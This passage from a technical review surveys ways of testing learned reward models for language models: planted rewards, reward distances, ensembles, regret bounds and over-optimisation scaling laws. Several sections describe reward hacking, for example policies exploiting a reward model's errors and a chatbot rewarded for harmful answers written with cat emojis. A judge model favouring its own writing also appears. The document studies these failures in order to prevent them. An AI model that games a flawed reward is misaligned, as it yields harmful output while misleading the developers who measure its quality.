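The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. However, these correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one was bound to make accuracy look like a poor predictor. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the policy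 eventually starts to exploit a reward model's mistakes. For best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Low variance is also a problem for anyone who reuses the final critic from adversarial imitation, since its scores may have become nearly equal.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar gap in fiction: judges that agreed more often with the preference labels did not always train better story-writing models. Qwen3 models were trained to choose the better of two stories, either directly or after some reasoning. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that had learned from votes on Reddit stories. The reasoning judges agreed with these labels more often at every size. Yet when each kind of judge supplied preferences for training a story-writing model, the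 same 32-billion-parameter judge rated the model trained with the direct judge higher in seven of eight settings. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning may not be the cause. In another test, a version of a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better story-writing model than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

### Planting a reward and trying to recover it

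A benchmark can't show whether IRL found the reward behind the demonstrations, because nobody knows what that reward was. In a planted-reward test, the researcher chooses the reward, trains a model on it, and uses the model's answers as demonstrations. IRL infers a reward from those answers, and the researcher can compare it with the chosen one.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters using a known reward, a toxicity classifier that scored less toxic text higher. To recover the reward, they fitted a weighted sum of the original model's internal activations so that non-toxic text from the demonstrator scored higher than toxic text from the model before training. This pairing made the task easier because it already sorted the text by toxicity, the property they hoped to recover.

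On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the smaller model's recovered reward classified 84.2% correctly and the larger model's classified 88.5% correctly. The planted classifier did slightly worse than the larger model's recovered reward. So this test measured how well a reward detects toxicity, which differs slightly from how closely it matches the planted reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the starting models on the recovered rewards. The table gives the measured probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

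| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| On the planted reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| On the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| On a reward recovered from a poor demonstrator | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the planted one. The larger model provides little evidence, because even the planted reward hardly changed its behaviour.

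The last row shows the closest that either of these planted-reward studies comes to testing flawed demonstrations. In some runs, the demonstrator's reinforcement learning had gone badly, and its answers mixed toxic and non-toxic text. For the smaller model, the reward recovered from these answers was right only about half the time, and training on it made the model more toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues didn't vary the demonstrator's quality, so the result doesn't show how poor a demonstrator must be before recovery begins to fail.

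*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the same researchers, reports a larger test. The planted reward was again a toxicity classifier, and the demonstrators wrote continuations of about 20 tokens. The recovered reward scored the demonstrator's continuation above the original model's in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With a planted reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

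Even these figures may partly reflect differences in which model wrote the text. Before training, the tested models wrote toxic continuations for 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts. If a reward could detect only whether a text was toxic, and the demonstrator never wrote anything toxic, the reward would identify the demonstrator's text in the 26% of pairs, at most, where the other text was toxic. It would be right about half the time in the rest, for an accuracy of at most 63%. To reach 75%, a reward must also use finer degrees of toxicity or other differences between the two models.

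Training a model on the recovered reward revealed problems that accuracy would not have predicted. Bou, Patel and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and updated their estimate of the reward after each. The reward from the first round led to unstable training and more toxicity, and some of the model's continuations shrank to fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as the planted classifier did. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round was right on 76.0% of pairs, and one fitted over five rounds was right on 75.2%.

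A planted test covers only the kinds of error the researcher builds into it. These demonstrators had trained directly on the planted reward, so there was no reason to expect them to share a misconception about it. Kim and colleagues' programmed specialists are a partial exception, because each lacked some of the knowledge the task required.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, a single number could express how far the recovered reward is from it. Subtracting one reward from the other won't work, because two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same best policy. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes harmless differences of this kind and then measures the correlation ρ between what remains:

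distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree perfectly and 1 if they are opposites. STARC, a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues published in 2023, also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward a policy could lose in the worst case by following the wrong reward.

For complete answers, removing the harmless differences only means subtracting each prompt's average reward. It is much harder to decide which answers to include. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

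| Answer | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | −1 | 2 |

If good, mediocre and harmful answers are equally common in the sample, the EPIC distance is 0.87. If only 1% of the sampled answers are harmful and the rest are split evenly between good and mediocre, the distance falls to 0.29, and at 0.1% it is 0.09. The two rewards then look almost identical, although a policy that maximised the recovered reward would always write the harmful answer. Real prompts have far too many possible answers to list, and a sample from a language model contains few of the strange ones.

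Both measures also ignore scale, so they treat a reward and its double as the same. With a fixed KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β, so the two rewards can produce very different policies. In a small trial with made-up sentences, Joselowitz and colleagues instead used a rank correlation, which also ignores scale. The correlation was 0.40. A value of 1 would mean that the recovered reward put everything in the true order.

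### How certain is the estimate?

Even when the true reward is unknown, a developer can test whether the data determine a single reward. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Armstrong and Mindermann, among others, predict this ambiguity, which would affect any reinforcement learning that used the scores.

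A developer can use such disagreement by training an ensemble of reward models from different random starts and subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If five reward models all give an answer a score of 2, the result is 2. If they score another answer 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average is higher, at 3, but the standard deviation is 2.28, so the result is 0.72. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists ensembles among the methods that limit the harm from optimising a flawed reward. It cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the statement that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

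Bou, Patel and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which gives every candidate reward a probability. They began with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight in the reward. Pairs of answers then shifted and narrowed these curves, through the Bradley-Terry formula. The result distinguishes two reasons for being unsure which of two answers is better:

| Candidate rewards | Average probability that A is better | Total uncertainty | Part due to disagreement |
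|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| One gives 90%, the other 10% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 |

In the top row, the candidate rewards all give the options similar scores, and more data might not change that. In the bottom row, more data could show which candidate is right.

Bou, Patel and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty in the recovered reward was useful by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to identify the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88. The average reward scored about 0.63 to 0.70, and an ordinary toxicity classifier scored close to chance.

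They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and an answer's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula, which for a weighted sum of features φᵢ is

variance of r(y) = Σ σᵢ² · φᵢ(y)²

Here σᵢ² is the remaining uncertainty about weight i. Each feature φᵢ is measured from its average in the training data, so an unusual answer has larger φᵢ and therefore a larger variance. The variance is useful for flagging unfamiliar text, but it isn't separate evidence that the reward is right about familiar text.

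None of these methods detects an error that the demonstrators share. In the earlier example of a careful writer and a careless one, 45% of the pooled answers were right, and the inferred reward was 0.20 lower for the right answer than for the wrong one. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (right minus wrong) runs from about −0.40 to just below zero. With 40,000 answers in the same proportions, it runs from −0.22 to −0.18, so the reward is still higher for the wrong answer. The models in an ensemble trained on the same data would make the same mistake.

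### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

A policy can perform terribly even when the reward it was trained on is nearly right on average. Lukas Fluri and five co-authors proved this, and Fluri summarises the proofs in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*. They measure a policy's success by its regret, which is the true reward it gives up compared with the best policy, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies.

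In the three-answer example, suppose the harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the data used to fit the reward. If the recovered reward is wrong by 3 on that answer and right on the others, its average error is 0.003. But the policy that maximises the recovered reward always writes the harmful answer and has the highest possible regret. Average error weights each answer by how common it is in the training data, and optimisation can make a rare answer common.

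Fluri and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a chatbot is trained to refuse dangerous requests. The training data might include many harmful answers in ordinary English but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score the emoji versions highly with hardly any effect on its training error, and reinforcement learning could then train the chatbot to give those answers.

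A small enough error does guarantee low regret, provided every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data. For a single prompt, it is sufficient that

average error < (1/√2) × probability of the rarest answer × regret allowed

with the error measured as a share of the reward's range. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of 10%, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. The true limit can't be much looser, because Fluri and colleagues prove that their bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

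Choosing the data more carefully may not be enough either. Suppose there are 100 ways to write a bad answer and they have no text in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. A reward that is wrong only about that kind of bad answer has an average error of at most 1% of its range. If the developer accepts errors of that size, no dataset rules out a bad policy.

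A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference model writes the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the other two equally often. The best policy for the recovered reward then writes the harmful answer 0.4% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Fluri and colleagues prove that, at any fixed penalty weight, high regret remains possible if, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. This condition is probably common, because language models give nearly all possible answers a tiny probability.

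These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model can be compatible with the data, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They also assume a fixed dataset, whereas adversarial methods keep adding the policy's latest answers to the critic's training data. This should make newly exploited answers less rare in that data, so the critic is less likely to score them incorrectly.

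### How far can a developer push a learned reward?

The practical version of this test is to optimise the reward harder and harder while measuring true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the data for training other reward models and then graded the policies that resulted. For best-of-N, they found that true reward followed a simple curve:

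true reward = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

The KL divergence is from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, true reward peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25. The KL divergence for best-of-N is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so we can work out what each N would do:

| Answers sampled | KL from start, in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
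| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

Many studies of learned rewards use best-of-16, which in this example stops well short of the peak. A reward can pass that test and still fail under reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its starting point. Reaching 25 nats by best-of-n sampling would take nearly 200 billion answers per prompt.

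For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b log d). In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true reward available at a given distance from the start, and acted mainly as a way of stopping sooner. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. SPIN and DITTO use the same kind of loss as DPO, so they may have the same problem.

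More recent work asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support, which grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers. Once the KL divergence exceeds about log M, moving the policy further can't be expected to help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best.

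Aouad and colleagues tested the law on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Under the simplest form of the law, that 500-fold increase in data would raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Across ten settings, the law explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. In the setting with the best fit, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, almost as much as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The law also held when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The study did not test labels with a shared bias, and the law covers comparisons, not demonstrations.

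*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that repeatedly retraining the reward on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round brings a smaller gain. The fiction experiments by Raychev and colleagues suggest that the quality of the judge also matters. They rated story-writing models on a chess-style scale throughout training. By the end, models trained by direct judges had fallen an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 points for those trained by reasoning judges. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest story-writing model also peaked earlier than the smaller ones. In these runs, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model gave much higher ratings, even at the lowest value they tried.

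Another test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that in control tasks, a reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail for a new one. Adversarial imitation seems especially prone to this failure because its critic only has to correct the current model. PARED's frozen critic failed similarly, by continuing to reward extra length.

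### Who judges the result?

Optimisation tests need a measure of true quality. For mathematics and code this can be a verifier, but for most writing it is another language model. Such judges make many mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which Wiliński and colleagues used to evaluate PARED, scored 77.7% overall on RewardBench 2. It scored 67.4% on factual accuracy and 57.5% on precise instructions, where the task was to find one good answer among four.

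Random mistakes by a judge, like random mistakes in preference labels, make differences look smaller. A consistent bias is more serious because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two methods are equally good, but in a fifth of comparisons the judge picks the answer in a familiar style regardless of quality. The method with that style then wins 60% of comparisons.

Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. The risk of this bias is greatest when one model both writes the demonstrations and judges the results, as GPT-4 did for Sun and van der Schaar. The risk is smaller when the judge and the demonstrator come from different companies, as in PARED's main experiments, but it remains because the two models may have learned similar preferences.

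Raychev and colleagues checked their result by using a second judge, a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best stories from writers trained by the two kinds of judge. The writers trained by the direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). The sample is too small to confirm or refute the original ranking, and the second judge belongs to the same model family as the first.

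Comparing answers in pairs can also hide a fault that is obvious in a larger sample. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated writer opened with the same line, a pattern that a judge reading one pair at a time cannot detect.

The table lists the main tests, what each can miss, and some of the demonstration-based studies that used them.

| Test | What it can miss | Studies that used it |
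|---|---|---|
| Telling demonstrations from model answers | Poor quality, if authorship is easier to detect | Wiliński and colleagues; Bou, Patel and colleagues |
| Agreement with quality labels or task scores | Errors on the policy's own answers; gaps too small for training | Zeng and colleagues; Wulfmeier and colleagues |
| Planted reward | Human errors that the artificial demonstrators don't make | Joselowitz and colleagues; Bou, Patel and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
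| Distance between rewards | Errors on answers outside the sample; differences in scale | None of the language-model studies in this table |
| Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty | Errors that all the candidate rewards share | Bou, Patel and colleagues |
| Best-of-N | Flaws that appear only under stronger optimisation | Sun and van der Schaar; Wiliński and colleagues; Fanconi and colleagues |
| Training a new policy on the frozen reward | Flaws that appear only with longer training | Joselowitz and colleagues; Bou, Patel and colleagues; Wiliński and colleagues |
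| Training a policy and checking it with a verifier | Anything the verifier doesn't measure | Cai and colleagues; Fanconi and colleagues; Choudhury |
| Training a policy and asking a language model to judge | Biases that favour the demonstrator's style; lack of variety | Zeng and colleagues; Shaikh and colleagues; Wiliński and colleagues |
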